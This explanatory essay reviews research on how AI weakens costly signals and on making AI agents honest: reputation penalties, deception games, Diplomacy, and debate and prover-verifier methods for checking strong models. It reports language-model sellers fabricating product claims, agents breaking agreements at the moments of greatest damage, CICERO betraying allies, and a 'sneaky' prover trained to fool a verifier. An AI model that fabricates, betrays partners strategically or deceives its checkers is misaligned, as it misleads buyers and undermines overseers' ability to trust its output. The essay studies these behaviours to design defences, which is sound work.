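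Cowgill and colleagues also show that AI can make judgments more accurate. Suppose experts' pitches score 8 on average and non-experts' score 4. If AI adds 1 point for experts and 3 for non-experts, the gap shrinks from 4 to 2, and evaluators will confuse the two groups more often. If it adds 3 for experts and 1 for non-experts, the gap grows to 6. Even if both groups gain 2 points on average, evaluators will make more mistakes if the gains vary unpredictably from person to person. AI therefore has to help experts considerably more before it improves screening. (In theory, it could also help non-experts so much that a weaker pitch was the mark of an expert, but then non-experts could simply ask for a weaker pitch.)

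Overall, ChatGPT seemed to help non-experts slightly more than experts, though this could have been chance (p = 0.072). Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately, perhaps because their English had obscured what they knew. The harm from AI writing therefore depends on why the old signal was hard to produce. AI destroys information if producing the signal took the ability employers wanted, but it may reveal more than it hides if the difficulty came from something irrelevant.

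### Does AI undermine "mental proof"?

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) extends the argument from job applications to social life. A *mental proof* is a visible act that gives others good reason to believe something about a person's mind, such as that the person cares or understands. It can work as a costly signal, because someone who didn't care wouldn't make the effort. It can also work as a *proof of knowledge*, a term from cryptography for a test that someone with the knowledge can always pass and someone without it almost always fails.

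In a sincere apology, an accurate account of the harm shows that the offender understands it, and the effort of working it out shows that the relationship matters to them. With AI, someone who neither understands the harm nor cares about the relationship can write a similar apology. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the damage to be worst for people without institutional backing or an established reputation. One example is a student in a country without a working accreditation system, whose thoughtful email might once have persuaded a busy professor to help.

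They cite an experiment by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI to correct spelling or grammar did not have this effect. The experiment supports the idea that effort matters, but their larger claim is that people will also start to doubt apologies written without AI. The weaker response to letters written without Freelancer.com's tool is better evidence for that claim, though it comes from hiring, where less depends on sincerity.

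Writing a job post can also show that an employer is serious about hiring. In a randomized experiment by Wiles and Horton (2024), some employers on an online job market could have AI draft their job posts. These employers spent 40% less time writing and were 20% more likely to post a job, but each post was 18% less likely to lead to a hire, so the total number of hires didn't change. Having to write the post themselves had apparently discouraged employers who weren't committed to hiring. With AI drafting available, more workers applied for jobs that were never filled.

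AI doesn't remove all evidence of effort, though. Workers on Freelancer.com submitted more than three-quarters of AI-written letters within a minute of using the tool, but a given worker was more likely to win a job after spending longer editing the letter. About three extra minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29-percentage-point higher chance of winning, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues warn that the editing may not have caused the increase, since workers may take more care over jobs that suit them. Still, the result fits the theory of mental proof, in which a signal can still work, though less well, if AI only halves the effort everyone needs to produce it.

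The evidence on who loses most is mixed. Cowgill and colleagues' results suggest that a student whose poor English had hidden her knowledge might gain from AI. A student who showed commitment mainly through the effort she put into her email would lose, as would a newcomer without a reputation. Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge that some people may be better off when a costly signal disappears, depending on what replaces it.

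### Rationing papers on arXiv

Scientists face a similar problem with arXiv, a website where they post papers before peer review. Writing a paper used to take long enough to limit how many anyone could submit. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that AI has put this limit in doubt. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they produced almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

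arXiv had already tried other remedies. The Decoder describes a policy of relying on outside peer review to filter review articles and position papers, which moves the cost of checking to journals and conferences. arXiv also introduced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), it requires incontrovertible evidence, such as citations of papers that don't exist. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that arXiv could police this at scale. The penalty also does little to deter papers that are correct but trivial, because their authors can easily remove such evidence.

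arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month since October 1, 2026. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Rejected papers also count toward it because moderators have to spend time on them too (闻乐, 2026).

Under the limit, each submission uses up a chance to submit something else. A researcher with one good paper and three trivial ones therefore has a reason to hold back two of the trivial ones. But an author with only two trivial papers loses nothing by submitting both, while a researcher with five good papers has to delay three. The limit encourages people to choose among their own papers, but it doesn't separate careful authors from careless ones. It may even burden the best researchers most, when a separating signal needs to burden them least. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time of volunteer moderators,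 even though AI can help researchers get results in days instead of months.

In October, the first month of the new limit, arXiv still received about 42,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Research groups can get around the limit by having different co-authors submit, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted. But the total could grow even if nobody did this, since 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach 42,000. One month of data isn't enough to tell how many papers the limit held back. The limit should at least stop a single person from flooding the moderators.

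### What replaces a cheap signal, and who pays?

Track records are the easiest replacement signal for employers to use, because platforms already display them. Relying on them hurts newcomers most. The share of workers in Galdin and Silbert's sample who were applying without ever having won a job on the platform rose from 71% before ChatGPT to 84% afterwards, so more applicants lacked a reputation just as employers were relying on it more. Some employer has to take the risk of hiring a newcomer first. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, which let employers judge the work itself but leave them to pay for bad hires.

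Live tests can show what applicants know, because an interviewer can ask follow-up questions that applicants couldn't prepare for. But they take time for both sides. Interviewing 63 applicants for ten minutes each would take more than ten hours, for a job that pays about $108. Employers therefore still need a quicker signal to decide whom to test. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, evaluators' demand for more expensive information, such as background checks, rose by 6–9% when writers could use ChatGPT. Remote interviews may be unreliable too, if AI can feed applicants the answers. Employers could insist on meeting in person, but that would be hardest on people who live far away.

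A flat application fee can deter unsuitable applicants, just as a begging cost that is the same for all chicks can deter well-fed ones. Suppose a job brings a profit of $50, and a suitable applicant has a 4% chance of getting it while an unsuitable one has a 1% chance. An application is worth $2 to the suitable applicant and 50 cents to the unsuitable one, so a $1 fee should deter only the unsuitable one. But the suitable applicant would pay an average of $25 in fees for each job won, which is half the profit. Fees would also exclude capable people who can't afford to keep applying.

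Freelancer.com limits applications and charges for extra ones. In 2023, free members could apply for six jobs a month, while paying members got 50 applications for $4.99 or 100 for $8.95. Cui and colleagues think these limits may help explain why the number of applications didn't surge after the AI tool's launch. But at about ten cents per application, the paid plans probably do little to discourage unsuitable applicants. Employers also can't see a worker's plan, so they can't tell whether an applicant had six applications to use or a hundred.

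A platform could make that choice visible by letting each worker mark a few applications a month as favourites. A mark would be free, but it would be a credible sign of interest because the worker could not then use it on another job. It would reveal little about ability, which employers would still have to check in some other way.

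## Can reputation and penalties make honesty pay for AI agents?

A track record helps buyers choose a seller, and it can also give the seller a reason to be honest if lies damage it. Telling models to be honest works poorly on its own. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write product listings for a simulated online market and told them to claim only features their products really had. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the claims the models added were still fabrications, which the study defines as claims that the product's full record doesn't support.

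Much of the pressure came from the instructions. One version told sellers that their only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness. Another ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take to include the honesty rule. The figures therefore show how weak an honesty rule is against conflicting orders, and a seller without such orders might lie much less. Yang and colleagues also tried six wordings of the rule. Only one helped much, a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty. It helped only two of the four models, whose rates fell to 43% and 48%. All four models are now more than a year old.

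### Deducting reputation for complaints

A platform usually can't check whether a jacket is waterproof or a shampoo organic. It sees only complaints, which are unreliable because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake and some misled buyers never complain. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty called CARP that needs nothing else. Each seller has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which appears as a rating of up to five stars and recovers gradually. After each round, the platform deducts

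*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the complaint rate and *τ* is the rate that the platform forgives as noise. The overall severity is *c*, and *λ* determines how much more severely the platform treats highly rated sellers.

Suppose *c* is 1, *λ* is 3.6 and *τ* is 0.075, and 20% of a seller's buyers complain, which is 0.125 above the forgiven level *τ*. A five-star seller (*r* = 1) loses 4.6 × 0.125 = 0.575, or almost three stars. A one-star seller (*r* = 0.2) loses 1.72 × 0.125 = 0.215, slightly more than its entire rating. An honest seller that gets mistaken complaints from 5% of its buyers loses nothing, because 5% is below *τ*.

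Highly rated sellers face a larger deduction because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinize them less. With *λ* at 3.6, a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about the lowest-rated seller as about the highest-rated one. The platform can't test this assumption, since it never learns which buyers were misled. If buyers expect more from a five-star seller and complain more readily, the formula deducts too much from highly rated sellers.

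In simulated markets built from real product catalogues, honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP. They kept 91% under a flat penalty of three times the complaint rate, and 89% under a version of CARP that forgave no complaints. With all four models, CARP also had the best combined score for protecting buyers and honest sellers. Part of this protection came from low-rated liars reaching fewer buyers, which didn't require anyone to become more honest.

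Buyers needed help identifying dishonest listings. When language models acted as shoppers, they chose a listing with invented features over an honest listing for the same product at least 80% of the time. Their choice was reasonable because they couldn't tell that the features were invented.

### The note that changed the sellers' behaviour

The penalty by itself hardly changed what sellers wrote. To find out what did, Yang and colleagues compared four groups of sellers.

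| Penalty for complaints | Note to the seller | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | High |
| None | Neutral advice to review its work | Within 4 percentage points of the first group |
| CARP | The same neutral advice | Almost no further change |
| CARP | Note about the fall in reputation | 17–62 points lower than with neutral advice and no penalty |

The note in the last row comes from an added step called SPARC, which followed any round in which a seller's reputation fell. The note told the seller that its latest change to the listing was hurting it and should be reversed. When the note appeared for only one round, sellers went back to fabricating once their reputations recovered. With a reminder that stayed in place for the rest of the run, fabrication settled at 20% for Llama 3.3 and 16% for Gemma 3, the two models that had fabricated most.

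Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, because they lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying reduced their sales. But the note told the sellers what had caused the loss and what to do about it, so they may simply have obeyed. Separating the two explanations would have required a group that received the same note without losing any reputation. The researchers did test sellers whose instructions always explained how false claims damage reputation. Those sellers still fabricated about half of their added claims, so knowing the rule was not enough to make them honest.

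A real platform could send a similar note whenever a seller's rating fell, although the seller's operator would decide whether the agent saw it. Penalties could also work even if the agents learned nothing, as long as operators replaced those that lost sales. More capable models might work out the connection between lies and lost sales on their own, but this experiment can't show that.

### Who should investigate?

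CARP relies on buyers who lose nothing by complaining, but finding liars often uses up someone's resources. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) simulates this problem with a *public goods game*, in which agents choose whether to contribute to a common pool. In the basic game, five agents can each contribute 1, and the game triples the total and divides it equally among them. If all five contribute, each makes a net gain of 2. If one holds back, it gains 2.4 and each of the others gains 1.4.

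Some agents free-ride openly and risk punishment. Deceivers only pretend to contribute, so ordinary punishers leave them alone. *Interrogators* give up some of their payoff to question apparent contributors and fine the deceivers they catch. Agents can also stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff. Each simulation started with 100 open free-riders and ran for 100,000 rounds, during which agents tended to copy strategies that earned higher payoffs.

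Central punishers in the table pay a fixed amount in every game, while individual punishers pay for each offender they punish.

| Who is present | Cooperative agents, weaker copying | Cooperative agents, strongest copying |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of punisher, no deceivers | 99% | 99% |
| Both kinds of punisher, with deceivers | 19% | 20% |
| Deceivers, interrogators, central punishers | 19% | 19% |
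| Deceivers, interrogators, individual punishers | 20% | 20% |
| Deceivers, central punishers that also interrogate | 14% | 13% |
| Deceivers, individual punishers that also interrogate | 28% | 77% |

Deceivers destroyed the cooperation that ordinary punishment had kept almost perfect. Adding separate interrogators barely helped. Cooperation recovered only when individual agents dealt with both kinds of free-rider and agents always copied the more successful strategy.

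Sarkadi and colleagues take this as evidence for decentralized enforcement. Their payoff settings may explain some of the result, because central punishers lost 0.7 per game even when there was nobody to punish. The successful society was also unusual, with about 74% investigators and only 3% ordinary contributors. Investigators didn't have to question each other, so investigating reduced their payoffs very little once most agents were investigators. That would be hard to reproduce in a market made up mostly of buyers and sellers.

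Heavier fines reduced deception wherever there were interrogators, but they increased cooperation only when the interrogators also punished open free-riders. Under central enforcement, fines began to help only at about a thousand times their normal level. Deceivers with near-perfect communication skills took over even in the successful society, because of the model's assumption that skill makes lying easier and harder to detect. AI agents may be closer to that level of skill than most people are.

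### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Sarkadi's deceivers cheat in every game they play. An agent that can choose when to cheat is harder to deter. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied such agents in Diplomacy, where seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. All players move at the same time, and the agents could agree on joint plans before moving.

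When the software enforced these agreements, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. Without enforcement, an agent could accept a plan, assume its partner would follow it, and then choose the move that was best for itself. Agents that did this won two to three times as often as those that kept their word.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement with them, which greatly reduced the cheats' advantage. Others retaliated by choosing moves that maximized their own chance of winning minus the cheat's chance. For example, suppose one move gives the retaliator a 20% chance and the cheat 15%, while another gives them 18% and 8%. The retaliator picks the second move because the difference is 10 points instead of 5, giving up 2 points of its own chance to punish the cheat.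 When most players retaliated this way, frequent cheats won less often than honest agents.

The researchers then tuned a cheating agent to play against six retaliators. It learned to wait until breaking an agreement would gain it a lot and its opponents were too weak to respond. It kept 99.7–99.8% of its agreements and typically broke its first one about four-fifths of the way through the game. It won only 1.0–1.7% more often than the retaliators. Retaliation therefore made communication almost entirely truthful, but the few broken promises came when they could do the most damage, which the share of promises kept doesn't show.

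Retaliation was also not quite stable. When many agents cheat, punishing them hurts the retaliator's own results, so it could be tempted to stop punishing or start cheating. Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

Meta's CICERO, which played Diplomacy with people in ordinary language, did not face such a population of retaliators. CICERO's developers had described it as largely honest and said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. A 2023 survey by Peter Park and colleagues, also called *AI Deception*, examined transcripts of its games and found that it broke deals once an alliance no longer helped it win.

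### When a good reputation is worth stealing

Cheating is worthwhile late in a game because little time remains for punishment. An agent that can abandon its identity can end its game at any time and start another. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation determines how much business it receives. In each period, the agent can either earn an honest fee or steal some of the money clients have entrusted to it and start again.

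Suppose a well-regarded agent handles $1,000 per period for a 10% fee. It could instead steal half the money and set up a new identity for $20, netting $480 this period compared with $100 from honest work. If each period of delay reduces the value of income by 10%, a permanent stream of honest fees is worth $1,000 today. If the agent also earns nothing while it rebuilds its reputation, stealing every six periods is worth about $1,024, more than honest work, but stealing every seven periods is worth only about $920.

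A better reputation gives an agent more future business to lose, but also more money to steal now. Gatta and colleagues derive conditions under which the increase in money to steal outweighs the increase in future business, so that the most trusted agents are the most tempted to steal. In the example, an agent that handles less than $50 would gain nothing from theft even in the short run, because the cost of a new identity would cancel out the extra money.

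A forfeitable deposit can restore the incentive to be honest. The agent with $1,000 would have to deposit $400 to make theft unprofitable even if it placed no value on future business. If tying up that money costs 5% per period, the deposit takes $20 out of the agent's $100 fee. An agent that values its future business would need a smaller deposit. Too large a deposit burdens honest agents for no benefit and may weaken their incentive to invest in good service.

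CARP is also less effective when sellers can easily register new identities. The five-star seller in the earlier example fell to about 2.1 stars. If new sellers start with three stars, that seller could register again and lose only two stars instead of almost three. The platform could start newcomers at one star, but this would penalize honest newcomers because any of them might be a cheat who had registered again.

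### Bought praise and false complaints

In January 2026, developers launched ERC-8004, a system for registering AI agents and publishing feedback about them on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single organization controls. Anyone can register or rate an agent. The system blocks ratings from the accounts that officially own or operate the agent, but an owner can get around this by opening another account.

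*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 agent registrations and 150,000 ratings on three blockchains. Only 3–15% of registered agents had a valid description and a working service. About 99% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent.

An average rating is easy to manipulate. If an agent has ten ratings averaging 85 out of 100, five extra ratings of 100 raise its average to 90. On the cheapest blockchain, those five ratings would cost less than one and a half cents. The median agent needed one extra rating to reach 90. The median agent on that blockchain had received only 70 cents in payments, so there was not much to steal yet. Even so, this was about 259 times the cost of one rating.

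Xiong and colleagues looked for *Sybil* reviewers, meaning many accounts controlled by one person, by tracing where each account first got its money. They flagged 59–91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Removing the flagged ratings would leave 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, and 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains, with no ratings. A shared source of money doesn't prove shared control, since one company could fund many unrelated users. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks automated. Flagged ratings raised scores on Ethereum but tended to lower them on the other two blockchains, so not all of them were bought praise.

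False complaints can be as harmful as false praise. Suppose an honest five-star seller under CARP makes 100 sales and gets five mistaken complaints. A rival then buys ten items and complains about all of them, raising the complaint rate to 13.6%, and the seller loses about 1.4 stars. Because CARP penalizes highly rated sellers more severely, rivals would gain the most by targeting the best ones. Yang and colleagues tested random mistakes and a seller that tried to exploit the complaints CARP forgives, but not rivals who complain maliciously.

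### Better records and smaller risks

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a real payment or task, using medians instead of averages, and limiting the influence of each principal rather than each account. Proof of payment is not enough by itself, because an owner can buy from its own agent and get most of the money back.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates providers differently for each buyer, using a record of 66 million payments between agents, worth $6.1 million in total. A provider's rating depends on chains of payments that connect it to providers the buyer already trusts. A thousand fake buyers that pay only each other are of little use because they have few links to the buyer's own network. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers spent in total, and was about 23 times as hard as under a standard method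 that looks for buyers with similar purchases. Such a system probably puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, since they have few links too. Payments are also evidence only that a provider has customers, so a provider that misleads its customers could still be rated well.

Buyers can also limit how much money they risk on a rating. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes such a limit because a buying agent that decides whether to pay directly from a public score may risk any amount on it. This fits Gatta and colleagues' model, where theft becomes worthwhile only once an agent handles enough money. But the limit would have to cover all of an agent's clients together, because twenty buyers who each risk $50 still give a dishonest agent $1,000 to steal.

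An agent's record also becomes less useful when its operator replaces the underlying model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should link an agent's operator, software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. But if every update erased the record, operators would have a reason to avoid improvements. It may work better to penalise the operator, who chooses the model and keeps the profits, and to show buyers how much of the record comes from the current version.

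### Goods whose quality buyers never learn

Even with a perfect identity system, reputation penalties work only if someone discovers the lie. A buyer may never find out whether a shampoo was organic. Economists call products like this *credence goods*. Under CARP with the settings above, the platform does not penalize complaint rates up to 7.5%. If misled buyers complain no more often than that, a seller can invent every claim without losing reputation.

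The penalty works better when complaints are informative but imperfect. Yang and colleagues calculated that a liar who optimized perfectly, staying just below the forgiven complaint rate, would mislead about 2% of buyers under their standard assumptions, and about 9% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. Language models that tried this strategy were much worse at it. They fabricated 47–77% of their added claims, lost reputation and still misled 24–35% of buyers. A more capable model might come closer to the optimum, which would harm buyers less but leave the liar unpunished.

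For credence goods, the platform needs evidence that buyers can't supply, such as laboratory tests of randomly chosen products. These tests deter lies best if the platform commits in advance to how often it will run them.

### Would full disclosure help?

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Should Know What?* that making agents reveal everything can make trade worse, even if it removes the hidden information that deception depends on. In one of their experiments, three buyers and three sellers took part in a *double auction*. Each buyer named the most it would pay and each seller named the least it would accept, all at the same time. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and a pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

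Under partial disclosure, agents knew their own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked. Under full disclosure, they knew everyone's exact figures. The table shows what percentage of the maximum gains from trade the agents achieved.

| Language model | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
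| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The agents became greedier when they could see how much the other side could give up and still profit. Suppose a buyer values a product at $80 and it costs the seller $40. If they don't know each other's figures, the buyer might bid $65 and the seller might ask for $55, so they trade. If they know the figures, the buyer might bid $45 and the seller might ask for $75, so they lose a profitable deal even though neither has lied.

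Full disclosure did help in more complicated trades, where two agents bargained over ten kinds of goods. Knowing each other's exact values helped them find better exchanges, and nine of the ten models gained more than under partial disclosure. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. In trades of only two goods, full disclosure raised some models' gains and lowered others'.

Erdogan and colleagues disclosed values and costs, not records of past honesty, so their results are not evidence against telling buyers which sellers have lied. But the two kinds of information can be hard to separate. A public payment history that proves an agent has real customers may also reveal what it has been willing to pay or accept, and a rival can use that in the next negotiation. Alon and colleagues' simulated seller similarly inferred a buyer's tastes from a single purchase.

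Agents can get around this by giving the sensitive details to a third party. In the trading experiments, a mediator that knew both agents' exact values proposed nearly optimal exchanges. In the same markets, agents bargaining directly did better when they had less information. The mediator was instructed to maximize the agents' combined gains, but one that secretly worked for one side would know exactly how much it could take from the other.

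## Can rival AIs be made to expose each other's falsehoods?

A reputation system can punish a lie only after someone discovers it, and buyers often don't. A rival seller may be better at exposing lies, because it knows the trade and gains a sale when the buyer learns the truth about a competitor. Economists have worked out when such rivalry brings out the facts, and AI researchers have tried to build it into training by having two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. The results are mixed and depend heavily on whether the judge can check what the two sides are arguing about.

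### When a competitor gains by disclosing

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies decision makers who get their information from parties with a stake in the decision. The parties can prove what they disclose, but they can also withhold information.

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two data-collection programs. Program A answers 90% of questions when it's running but is down one day in three, so it answers 60% overall. Program B answers 70% and is never down. Both sellers know all this and can prove any of it with logs they can't forge. A's seller will prove the 90% and say nothing about the outages, but B's seller can win the sale by proving the outages. The buyer then has every relevant fact, even if it never thought to ask about outages.

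A well-informed buyer might not need to hear from B's seller. If the buyer knows that outages matter and that A's seller would prove there were none if it could, it can treat silence as a sign of outages. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed. Competition can make up for a lack of that knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

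Rivals may share some interests. Suppose both programs break the online store's rules and could get the buyer banned. The buyer would do best to choose neither, but a seller that exposed its rival's violation would draw attention to its own. Both may stay silent, so the buyer can't rely on competition alone and also needs to be skeptical of what the sellers say.

Competition can't expose falsehoods if the sellers can't prove anything. A's seller can say "Mine never goes down, but B does" as easily as B's seller can say the reverse. The buyer hears the same two accusations whichever is true, so a buyer that began with even odds still has even odds. The bidders in Ying and colleagues' debates could cross-examine each other, but the client had no independent way to check either side.

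### How debate narrows the dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using rivalry to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents play a zero-sum game in which each answers a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information.

In their example, two agents debate where a judge should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she concedes. Each agent has a reason to attack the other's weakest claim, so the debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a point the judge can settle without comparing everything about Alaska and Bali.

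Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 43,390 and 38,635, but hers have to add up to 82,026, so at least one must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice gives counts for each half of that range, and they continue. After 20 splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge has checked 20 sums and whether one number is prime, instead of testing more than a million numbers. Doubling the range would add only one split.

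Irving and colleagues proved that, if both agents play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. They present the result as an analogy, since real agents don't play perfectly and human judges make mistakes. Their proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting.

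Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which agents argued about handwritten digits by revealing single pixels. The judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels, identified 88.9% of digits correctly with debate and 59.4% without. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, like sellers who can withhold evidence but not forge it. They note that debate can't settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

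In the checking game, the share of lies that survived rose in proportion to the cost of a check. A debate that leaves only one small point to check should lower that cost, so fewer lies should survive.

### Training arguments for a weaker checker

A related method uses rivalry only during training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small *verifier* to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" *prover* for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" one for incorrect solutions that fooled it. They then repeated the process, so that the verifier learned from the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions and the helpful prover learned to write solutions that a weaker system could follow.

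The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people checking solutions under time pressure judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

The method therefore also produces a better deceiver. The developer can discard it, but someone else could train one deliberately. The training also needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could tell the verifier which solutions were correct. The method is most useful if clear writing carries over to problems whose answers nobody knows.

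### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can always find the half that contains Alice's mistake. But the main objection to debate is that a dishonest agent can build an argument whose flaw neither agent can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and credits it to Barnes, who reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen naturally in earlier experiments.

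Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can refute her by finding 89, since 8,633 is 89 times 97. But if she makes the same claim about the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, no known method will find either prime in a reasonable time. A quick test still proves the product isn't prime, so both agents know at least one of Alice's ten claims is false. Bob can't tell which, though, and if he picks a range without a factor, the judge will find nothing wrong with it.

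An earlier remedy required the honest agent to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, which loses most of the savings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change Bob's role. Alice, the *prover*, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each claim is true. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the last round, Bob's estimate is compared with a human judgment. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob was, but only if she got the direction right.

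If Bob knows that exactly one of ten claims is false but not which one, he can give each a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that the argument as a whole fails. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 1 point, so hiding it gains her very little.

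Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gains small without needing much more computation than the prover. But an honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable to degree *ρ* if, whenever each of its smaller claims has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, its conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing.

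For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this majority, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing, even if errors tend to occur together. By contrast, an argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has a *ρ* of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make it fail every time. The method may reject such an argument even if it is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish sound but unstable arguments from false ones.

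The guarantee also has practical limits. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor that is 64 when Alice makes two claims at a time but more than a billion when she makes ten. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover can be tiny. With a *ρ* of 4 and three levels of smaller claims, it averages at least 1/256, while the last round alone can add or subtract up to 1. Noise in the judge's decisions could easily hide such a small reward during training. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

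### Does a debate help the judge?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a language model read each story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judges couldn't read the story, but software marked genuine quotations from it. The study compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

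In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers measured judges' beliefs before and after the debate, and about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments in both studies. The starting figures for the story questions come from judges who got no advice.

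| Questions and judges | One adviser, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, people | 60%, 78% | 60%, 88% |
| Stories, language models | 48%, 54% | 48%, 76% |
| Science and technology, people | 51%, 49% | 41%, 58% |
| Science and technology, GPT-5.2 | Not compared here | 85%, 90% |
| Science and technology, Claude Sonnet 4 | Not compared here | 85%, 79% |

Debate did better than a single adviser in each comparison, but the gain for people in the newer study is less impressive than it looks. Those who read debates started ten points below those who heard one adviser, so they had more room to improve, and they ended at 58%, eight points above chance. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase there, from 51% to 58%, was not statistically significant. Groups whose votes were weighted did better, rising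 from 46% to 65%.

The large gains with stories may have come partly from debaters supplying evidence that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found much weaker effects when judges had the same information as the debaters, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

To find the reason, Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model solve a programming problem or visual puzzle. A critic, another copy of that model, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the problem and the solution throughout. The researchers scored the judge's performance, giving equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

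The critic raised this score by 7–16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge worked through the problem itself instead of just summarizing the critic. By contrast, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, as judge, checked solutions in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. A critic can therefore make a judge less careful. With only five pairs, though, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two conditions from those of the models' general ability.

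Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. A buyer might therefore get most of the value of a debate by asking one rival for its best objection and checking whether that objection is correct.

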